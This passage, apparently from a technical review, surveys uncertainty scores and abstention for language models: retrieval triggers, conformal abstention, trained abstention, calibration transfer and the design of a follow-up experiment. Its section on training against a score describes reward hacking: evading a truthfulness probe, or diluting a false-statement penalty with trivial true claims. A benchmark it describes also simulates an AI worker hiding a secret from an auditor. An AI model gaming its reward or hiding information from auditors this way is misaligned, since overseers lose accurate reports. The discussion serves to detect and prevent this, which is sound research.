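| C | 2/50, 1/10, 29/40 | 0.88 | 60 | 55 |

B and C have the same AUROC. B distinguishes questions with a 40% chance of error from those with an 80% chance, but the system abstains on both, so the total penalty stays at 60. C finds ten questions with a 10% chance of error. Answering them adds one error, with a penalty of 5, but avoids ten abstentions.

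The cross-model comparison by Hamidieh and colleagues is a milder case. It greatly improved AUROC on HotpotQA but raised accuracy at 80% coverage by only three points.

### Retrieval triggered by uncertainty

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested the use of uncertainty scores to decide whether a model should search. They compared 27 scores with eight systems designed to make that decision, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The model first answered from memory. If a classifier fitted to the score predicted an error, the system fetched Wikipedia passages and the model answered again.

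The table shows the share of replies that contained the reference answer, with the number of searches per question in brackets. Maximum token entropy is the highest entropy at any token of the answer. DRAGIN, one of the purpose-built systems, monitors token probabilities as the model writes and can search several times with rewritten queries.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Maximum token entropy | DRAGIN |
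|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% (0.22) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% (0.73) | 48.0% (2.24) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.0% (2.56) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% (0.95) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% (1.00) | 13.4% (3.15) |

On TriviaQA, searching for every question reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. If the searches corrected 20% of the wrong answers, they must also have turned about 16% of the right answers wrong. Searching only when entropy was high avoided many of these new errors and needed far fewer searches, but accuracy was still only 1.4 points higher than with no searching, or seven questions out of 500.

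On the last three datasets, whose questions require combining several facts, the entropy rule triggered a search almost every time. Llama got 68 to 89% of these questions wrong when answering from memory, so an uncertainty score could improve little on always searching.

DRAGIN answered more questions correctly on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA although its signal was much worse at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.46 compared with 0.71 and 0.62 for maximum token entropy. Its advantage probably comes from searching repeatedly with better queries, which took 4.1 model calls per TriviaQA question instead of 1.2. Among the 27 uncertainty scores, the rankings by AUROC and by final accuracy had a correlation of 0.65, so the score that detected errors best was not always the best trigger for a search.

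The reported number of model calls understates the compute needed for scores that compare sampled answers. The reported number is about one plus the number of searches, which leaves out the extra samples.

### Abstention with a guarantee

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose the threshold for abstaining so that the rate of wrong answers has a provable limit. Their confidence score is the number of sampled answers that the model judges equivalent to the one it will show. With $n$ labelled calibration questions and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, they take the lowest confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

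$$\frac{n}{n+1} L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_n(\lambda)$ is the share of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. With 199 questions and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, since $(9 + 1)/200 = 0.05$.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, because with a poor one the system abstains more often. But it limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

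The limit also applies to the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a higher one. A simple bound that holds for 90% of calibration sets would add about 7.6 percentage points to the observed error rate instead of 0.5, and 7.6 points is already more than the 5% allowance. Finally, the limit holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

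When a model makes confident errors, meeting the guarantee can require withholding many correct answers. Suppose that on 8% of questions, all the model's samples give the same wrong answer. These errors have the highest possible confidence, so any threshold that allows the system to answer some questions also allows all of these errors. The system can then keep wrong answers below 5% only by answering nothing.

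With a Gemini Pro model, the method kept errors within the chosen limit. It abstained about as often as a log-probability threshold on TriviaQA, and less often than the threshold on Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with longer replies.

### Trained and untrained abstention

A developer can also train a model to abstain, or train a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on Qwen3-14B. Given a confidence threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1 - \tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns 0, so answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right exceeds $\tau$. A $\tau$ of 0.8 corresponds to the penalties of 5 and 1 used above.

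The simplest method applied a threshold to a calibrated version of P(True). The learned selector was a LoRA adapter trained on 8,000 labelled examples to judge answers. Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself in four ways. The table includes the one of these four versions that did best on TriviaQA. Utility is the average score per question over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

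| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among these | Utility | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong among these | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

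On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors. On Natural Questions, it improved AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787, but its utility was still lower than that of abstaining on every question. Human review of some answers found that exact matching had marked some right answers as wrong. Correcting for this brought the selector's utility closer to zero but did not make it positive.

Reinforcement learning results varied between training runs, and Terven and colleagues found no consistent benefit from any of the changes they tried. One difficulty is that training compares each reply's reward with the average reward of other replies to the same question. If all the replies attempt an answer, raising $\tau$ lowers every reward equally, so the comparison cancels the change and the model learns nothing about the higher penalty for errors.

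Trained abstention can reduce errors in two ways, by improving the answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two. At coverage $c$, the error rate among the answers shown is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{ans} - \frac{1-c}{c} \, G_{dis}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{ans}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{dis}$ is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

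Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects four answers and teaches the model to abstain on 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong. It now answers 80 questions and gets 21 wrong, an error rate of 26%. In the formula, this rate is $0.50 - 0.05 - 0.19$.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three factual datasets. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a semantic entropy threshold on the original model, set to the same coverage. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with an average $G_{ans}$ of five percentage points.

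They therefore tried training a model only for accuracy and using an external score to decide when it should abstain. With a probe as the score, this method had an average error rate of 26.0% at the same coverage as TruthRL, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.5% for the original model with a probe. Across three versions of TruthRL, the method had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of its lead came from Qwen3-8B, and it was slightly worse on average on the other two models.

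An external threshold is also easier to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining the model moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

Changing only the prompt takes even fewer resources. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for the model's confidence, principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that maximized its expected payoff would answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

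Zong and colleagues compared this with a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. On PopQA, the error rate among shown answers fell from 57.1% to 51.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 33.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but rose from 32.3% to 35.5% for GPT-5 mini. At that error rate, an answer from GPT-5 mini scored 0.29 on average, less than the 0.4 it would have scored by abstaining.

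GPT-5 mini also did not respond sensibly to the stakes. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but its error rate stayed at about 42%. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, the error rate fell to 28.5%.

### Problems that a model detects but does not act on

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested more directly whether models follow a scoring rule, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Based on a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, Moon prompted each model to abstain if its probability of being right was below $t$, with a score of $t$ for abstaining.

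At $t = 0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

A model that gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct would also abstain at all three thresholds. However, calibrated P(True) was above 50% on 46% of the same questions. Without the extra line, the higher threshold made the models abstain 5.5 percentage points less often, which no fixed set of probability estimates can explain.

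The models also failed when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to decide whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate on actual questions by only about three points.

Training did not reliably fix this. After fine-tuning on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, one model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. At 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% after Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words".

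Reasoning models can fail to abstain even after writing that a question lacks necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions with missing information, such as maths problems without a necessary premise. A language model judge checked whether the written reasoning mentioned what was missing.

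| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected a missing premise. In the rest, they often made up the premise and continued solving. Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it, and to stop if it is not. After this training, the models almost always abstained when they detected a missing premise.

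Training also increased abstention on answerable questions. Whether this makes decisions worse depends on how bad an error is relative to an abstention. Before training, the DeepSeek model answered all of these questions and got 8.2% wrong. After training, it abstained on 7.6% and got 5.6% wrong. If an error carries a penalty of 5 and an abstention a penalty of 1, the total penalty per 100 questions fell from 41 to about 36, so training helped even on questions that the model should have answered. If an error were only twice as bad as an abstention, training would have raised the total penalty.

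Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest why such signals don't affect the answer. Just before a model writes its first token, they calculate a margin by taking the highest logit of any token that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest logit of any token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. Across ten models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

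The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so one can see which parts favour answering and which favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues trained a switch on each part to find the ones the decision depended on, typically about 5% of them. The parts that favour answering tend to lie in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

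Strengthening the parts that favour abstention reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Disabling the parts that supposedly favour answering made models answer more often, which fits the account less well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

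A small classifier that takes the contributions as separate inputs made better decisions than the model. Unnecessary abstentions fell to 12.7%, and the share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points. Some of this gain may come from the classifier's threshold, which was chosen on validation data, while the comparison kept the model's own threshold of zero. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model gets an ordinary question wrong.

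### Thresholds that fail on new data

An external program can apply a threshold when the model doesn't do so reliably. Moon displayed an answer only if its calibrated P(True) exceeded $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of questions answered from 46% to 4% and increased accuracy on the answered questions from 71% to 89%. This worked because the calibration labels came from the same kinds of questions as the test questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which has more obscure questions, the system answered 29% of them with $t$ set to 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

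The learned selector that Terven and colleagues calibrated on TriviaQA had the same problem. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong. On TriviaQA, 11.3% were wrong, but on Natural Questions, 33.8% were.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether thresholds on 19 uncertainty scores catch the share of errors they are set to catch. For each score, they used 500 labelled answers to choose a threshold that should catch a given share, such as 80%, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 TriviaQA answers. The table shows the average gap between the target and actual shares for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points, over all targets from 0 to 100%.

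| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Eccentricity | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Degree score | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Most thresholds worked well on new questions from the same dataset, and many worked on the other trivia dataset too. Thresholds from maths problems were much less reliable. With P(True), the share of errors caught differed from the target by about 25 percentage points on average. AUROC does not measure this gap because it depends only on the order of the scores.

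Even if a threshold keeps flagging 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, it lets more wrong answers through as errors become more common. If 10% of all answers are wrong, about 3% of the unflagged answers will be wrong, but if half are wrong, 20% of the unflagged answers will be.

Recalibration on old data can also do harm. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method that estimates how often a reasoning model would repeat its answer. One version learned to make this estimate from token probabilities. It was well calibrated on the data it was fitted to, but it did worse than the raw probabilities on a different kind of maths problem.

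A badly placed threshold does less harm in retrieval. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved their retrieval triggers to new datasets, the accuracy of the final answers usually fell by less than 4%. The triggers tended to start searches more often than before, so extra searches made up much of the harm.

The prompt can also affect the scores. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made several scores worse at detecting errors. Scores that compare sampled answers were less affected than most.

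### Training against a score

A probe can make a model withdraw or correct a statement while it is writing, and the same kind of probe can serve as a reward in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) combines the two uses. The model learns to insert retractions and corrections into its answers, with one probe scoring the retractions and another scoring the corrections. The reward multiplies the probe's score by a language model's ratings for legibility and relevance, so an unreadable or off-topic correction gets a low reward even if its probe score is high.

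Most of the benefit came from these interventions. The paper attributes 35% to placing them in the text, presumably because the model then continues from a corrected statement, and 13% to the errors they resolved. Only 10% came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place.

A model trained with a probe as its reward can score higher by making fewer errors or by making errors that the probe misses. If the probe reads the model's own hidden states, training may change those states until the probe classifies false statements as true. *Features as Rewards* prevents this by running its probes on the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The trained model could still learn to word false statements in ways that these probes miss.

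A reward can also fail because of how it counts errors. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that models can exploit a penalty based on the share of false statements in long answers. If two of an answer's ten statements are false, adding ten trivial true statements halves the error rate from 20% to 10% without removing either error. The developers therefore give errors in central diagnostic statements more weight than errors in marginal ones, and apply the full penalty only once the model performs the medical task well enough.

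Uncertainty scores can become less accurate even if training never uses them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to answer correctly, semantic entropy, P(True) and log-probability often became much worse at detecting its errors. A probe remained fairly stable, but they had refitted it to the trained model with new labels, so we can't tell whether the old probe would still have worked.

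They also used one language model to judge the answers during training and a different one in the final test, so a model that had only learned to produce answers the first judge scored highly would have gained little in the results. The same precaution would suit experiments with probe rewards.

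## What each estimator would have to show in a follow-up experiment

Studies of ensembles, Bayesian methods and probes use different models, questions and labels, so nobody can rank the methods by their published AUROCs. A fair test would apply every method to the same answers and use each method's scores to control the same system.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code and tool use, with four main models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the methods scored the same stored answers, and those that compare samples used the same five samples. With Llama-3.1-8B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.784 across the datasets, compared with 0.732 for perplexity (sequence probability normalised for length) and 0.603 for semantic entropy.

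But the study includes no Bayesian methods or comparisons between models, and it doesn't measure abstention or any other action. None of its AUROCs is below 0.5, although many are barely above it, so the researchers seem to have reversed any score that pointed the wrong way. In a working system, the direction of each score has to be set in advance.

### Questions, answers and data splits

The main comparison needs an open-weight model because some methods require its activations or weights. The researchers could then repeat the text-based methods on a commercial model. Each model answers every question once, and every method scores that stored answer. A Bayesian adapter changes the model and may change its answers, so it needs a second test on the adapted model's own answers.

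The prompts should include short factual questions (some with several correct answers), questions about a supplied text, requests for long texts, and questions about invented things.

The data need four separate parts:

- one to train probes and adapters,
- one to choose settings and to fit combinations of scores,
- one to set thresholds,
- one for the final test.

All answers to the same question, or about the same source text, belong in the same part of the data split. Otherwise a probe could recognise a source from its training data. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe and then used the same data to learn how to combine its score with entropy. A probe looks more accurate on its training data than on new answers, so the combination may give its score too much weight, as they acknowledge.

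A further set of questions, from tasks that appear in none of the four parts, tests transfer.

### Equal computing cost

The experiment should count arithmetic operations as well as extra calls, because models differ in size. A standard model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. Five extra 50-token answers from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore take about 4 trillion operations, while one call to a 70-billion-parameter model that reads a 100-token question and a 50-token answer takes about 21 trillion. Reading is faster than writing for the same number of operations, so the experiment should also report time and price.

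Published running times can also omit part of the computation. Li and colleagues timed each method on up to 100 questions with Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds, nearly all of it to generate samples. They list SAR at 5.1 seconds even though it needs the same five samples, so that figure apparently excludes generating them.

A suitable limit would be the compute the tested model needs to generate five extra answers per question. Methods that need less can use the rest to improve the answer, for example by sampling several answers and returning the most common one. Training compute also counts toward the limit, divided by the number of questions the system will handle before it needs retraining.

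### Outcomes

The main outcome is net benefit, the amount that a score saves compared with ignoring it:

$$\text{net benefit} = C_{fixed} - C_{score}.$$

$C_{score}$ is the average penalty per question when the score determines the action, including penalties for any searches. $C_{fixed}$ is the average penalty under the best single policy, such as always answering, always searching or always abstaining. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 5 and an abstention has a penalty of 1, a model that errs on 30% of questions incurs a total penalty of 150 per 100 questions if it always answers and 100 if it always abstains. A score that reduces the total to 90 has a net benefit of 10 per 100 questions, because always abstaining is the better of these two policies. The researchers should set the penalties before the test and repeat the calculation with milder and harsher ones.

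The second measure is the error rate at fixed coverage, for example when the system answers 80% or 50% of the questions. It shows whether a score ranks answers well near the thresholds people would use, without assuming particular penalties.

A third measure tests whether a threshold achieves its target error rate. Phillips and colleagues choose a target $\alpha$, set the threshold on held-out answers and measure the actual error rate $R(\alpha)$ on new ones. Their target calibration error is the average of $|R(\alpha) - \alpha|$ over targets from 5 to 30%. When they used entropy-based scores with Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, the error rate did not fall below 15% unless the system abstained on almost every question. Adding a probe lowered this minimum. If a system abstains on every question, their measure uses the model's original error rate instead, so the experiment should also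 report coverage.

The researchers should split all three outcomes by error type and by semantic entropy. The samples that define the entropy groups must be separate from those the methods use. Otherwise, scores based on spread would fail in the lowest-entropy group by construction.

The experiment also has to make the split within each dataset. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled ten datasets and selected the 5% of answers with the least variation between samples. Among these, wrong answers had higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. Supporters of ensembles predict this pattern, but differences between the datasets could also produce it. If models often write bad summaries and also word their summaries differently, disagreement will be associated with error in the pooled data even if it can't tell bad summaries from good ones.

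### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, and the third with the lowest entropy contains 667 answers, 40 of them wrong. A score has an AUROC of 0.65 in this group. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC, $A$, from the number of wrong answers, $n_w$, and right answers, $n_r$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w n_r}},$$

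where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ is 0.481, $Q_2$ is 0.512 and $A^2$ is 0.4225, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.23 + 39 \times 0.059 + 626 \times 0.0896}{40 \times 627}} \approx 0.048.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.74. It excludes chance but includes 0.58, so the test could not show that this score is better than one with an AUROC of 0.58.

Comparing two scores on the same answers makes their difference less noisy, because a few unusually easy or hard errors affect both. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of about 0.048, so the gap of 0.07 is only 1.4 standard errors. Agnimo and colleagues bootstrap the comparison by drawing many random samples of the test answers with replacement and recomputing both AUROCs on each one.

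More right answers would barely improve precision. Doubling them to 1,254 lowers the standard error only from 0.0484 to 0.0478, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 errors. An 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.07 requires about 150 low-entropy errors. If these remain as rare as in the example, collecting that many would take about 7,500 questions.

Measuring net benefit also requires a large test set. Suppose two scores lead to different actions on 10% of 2,000 questions, with one system answering and the other abstaining. Relative to abstaining, a right answer adds 1 to net benefit and a wrong answer subtracts 4. If a fifth of these answers are wrong, the difference in net benefit has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 per 100 questions. With 7,500 questions, the margin is 1.4.

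Labelling mistakes distort AUROC most when errors are rare. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of the 627 right answers as errors, it adds about 13 false errors to the 40 real ones. Nearly a quarter of the answers marked as errors are then actually right, which lowers a true AUROC of 0.65 to a measured value of about 0.61. People should therefore check every low-entropy answer that the judge marks wrong, plus a random sample of those it marks right.

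### Pass conditions

Measures based on one model's answers have to outperform sequence probability with the same amount of compute. In Li and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, no method that compares samples had a higher average AUROC than perplexity. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, several did. The best was a version of SelfCheckGPT, which checks the shown answer against the samples. Its average AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.664 for perplexity. A measure must also have a higher net benefit than a system that uses the same five samples to choose a better answer and then applies a threshold to that answer's probability. Finally, it must outperform answer length within groups of answers of similar length.

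Cross-model disagreement has two conditions to meet. In the low-entropy group, it has to detect errors better than sequence probability does, with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. It also has to be more useful than simply returning the ensemble's most common answer or the stronger model's answer. AUROC can't settle the second point, because each system gives different answers, but cost can:

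| System, 100 questions | Errors before abstaining | Abstentions | Errors shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with cross-model disagreement | 30 | 25 | 12 | 85 |
| Stronger model, always answers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Stronger model with sequence probability | 20 | 15 | 10 | 65 |

In this invented example, disagreement beats the stronger model when that model always answers, but loses when the stronger model can also abstain, even using a very simple score. A fair comparison therefore gives the stronger model its own abstention threshold, provided that the model fits the budget.

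A Bayesian method would have to beat temperature scaling and a plain ensemble on free-text answers. The free-text equivalent of temperature scaling is to fit a curve that converts an answer's sequence probability into a chance of error. Since this can improve calibration with little compute, a Bayesian method must also lower the error rate at fixed coverage. The plain ensemble should be a LoRA ensemble that uses the same total compute for training and prediction as the Bayesian method. Researchers should report results for facts learned in fine-tuning separately from those for facts learned in pretraining, because a posterior over an adapter may cover only the facts learned in fine-tuning.

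A follow-up experiment should test whether a probe remains stable on new tasks and on an updated version of the model, with both the probe and its threshold frozen. Bakman and colleagues found that, on new questions from the same dataset, most thresholds caught a share of errors within about 5 percentage points of the intended share, so 5 points is a reasonable limit for the gap. LARS, a trained classifier that takes the text and its token probabilities as input, had an average gap of 4.8 points for GPT-4o mini on trivia when its threshold was set on trivia questions, and 28.9 points when it was set on maths problems.

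On the new tasks, a probe must catch the intended share of errors and also keep its net benefit positive, since it could catch that share by flagging nearly everything. If the updated model has hidden states of a different size, the old probe can't run on it. The experiment would then have to show how many new labels it takes to restore the probe's performance, and whether the savings justify that work.

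A combined score must beat the single score that performs best on validation data. Choosing that single score on the test data would set the standard unfairly high, and fixing it in advance would set it low. Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy was better than a probe for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813. For Qwen3-4B, the probe was better, at 0.888 against 0.844. A developer who tried both on a few hundred labelled answers would probably have picked the better one for each model.

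A plain average of the scores, put on a common scale, is another baseline to beat, because Bakman and colleagues found that simple averaging can work very well. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with semantic entropy in several ways, one of which switches between them according to how many different meanings the samples have. Errors that the model makes consistently and confidently are still hard to find, so the low-entropy group matters here too.

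### Access and cost

All the methods need labelled answers to set a threshold. The labels column in the table shows what they need beyond that.

| Estimator | Text | Token probabilities | Activations | Weights | Labels for fitting | Extra model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Yes | – | – | – | – | None |
| Sequence probability | – | Yes | – | – | – | None |
| Stated confidence | Yes | – | – | – | – | None, or one short reply |
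| P(True) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 1 |
| Discrete semantic entropy, degree score | Yes | – | – | – | – | 5–10 answers |
| CoCoA | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 5–10 answers |
| Cross-model disagreement | Yes | – | – | – | – | About 10 answers from 5 models |
| Second model's probability for the answer | Yes | Second model's | – | – | – | 1 reading by the second model |
| Bayesian adapter | – | Yes | – | Yes | Fine-tuning examples | About 2–5 runs |
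| Probe on the model itself | – | – | Yes | – | 200 or more | None |
| Probe on an observer model | Yes | – | Observer's | – | Hundreds to thousands | 1 reading by the observer |
| Combination of text-only scores | Yes | – | – | – | 100–200 | About 10 answers |

Anyone who can get text from a commercial model can run the text-only methods on it. They can also run the two methods that use a second model's probabilities or activations, if that second model has open weights. Bayesian adapters and probes on the commercial model itself generally require open weights or the provider's cooperation.

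Some commercial models provide token probabilities. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing two models' responses side by side, reports that they are available for OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onwards, and selected open models hosted on Fireworks and Together. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned probabilities only for OpenAI's models. Providers can change this with any release, so a system that relies on sequence probability needs a text-only alternative.

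Models that reason before they answer complicate the comparison, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. If the reasoning has already concluded that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model will give "Sydney" a probability near 1. Repeated sampling avoids this problem only if the model reasons from scratch for each sample, and all those reasoning tokens count towards the budget.

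### Benchmarks and software

Models make too few errors on easy benchmarks for this test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and that about 3% of SimpleQA's entries are faulty. Many of GPT-5's apparent errors could therefore be mistakes in the reference answers.

HalluHard is much harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge then finds the source, reads the full text where possible, and checks that the reference is right and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. These rates count single claims in the first three subjects and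 whole responses in programming.

For research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of claims. Testing uncertainty scores on these two types of error separately would be useful, since a score might detect an invented paper more easily than a wrong detail about a real one.

HalluHard contains no uncertainty scores, so researchers would have to add one for each claim. Its labels measure whether the citation supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The labels also need more checking, because on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 97.0% of reference labels but 87.9% of content labels. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content labels. The annotation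 took around ten hours. Claims from one conversation are not independent, because models sometimes repeat a wrong reference in later turns, so a bootstrap should resample whole conversations.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, released in October, take the opposite approach and simulate situations in which the exact probability of each outcome is known. In one, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name. It does so half the time, and otherwise the letter there is random. If an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and one of these appears at that position, the probability that the worker hid it is

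$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76.$$

The other two simulations concern peer review and loan defaults. Dai and colleagues gave 16 models written case descriptions with 25 solved examples, and measured the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those the models reported. GPT-5.6 Terra was closest on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest on loan defaults and the first simulation.

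This benchmark can't replace a test on hallucination errors, because its questions have yes-or-no outcomes and its texts follow fixed templates. But its true probabilities are known, so researchers could use it for preliminary checks of both the ensembles and the measures. They can test whether an ensemble's disagreement rises with the model's distance from the true probability, rather than with the randomness of the outcome. They can also test what score the true probabilities get on each measure. At every sample size Dai and colleagues tried, even the true probabilities received a positive score on a measure of calibration error across subgroups, because outcomes vary by chance. Researchers should therefore compare a small calibration error in the main experiment with what a perfectly calibrated score would get from the same number of answers.

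Existing software covers much of the rest. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes a Python library with a common interface for many uncertainty scores, including some that read a model's internal layers. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) used it for a broad comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, and Agnimo and colleagues followed its definitions for their 46 scores. The library is the natural choice for the open-weight part of the experiment. For learned scores, *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) provides uncertainty heads for Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. These would be good candidates for the frozen-threshold test because they are already trained.

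UQLM (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) suits commercial models better because it generates answers and scores them in one step through most providers' interfaces. It includes text-only scores, scores based on token probabilities, judgments by other models and weighted combinations, but nothing that reads activations or samples model weights. If the user supplies no grading function when UQLM tunes the weights of a combination, the model under test grades its own answers against the reference answers by default, which would undermine the experiment. A fair test needs a different grader, with people checking its labels.
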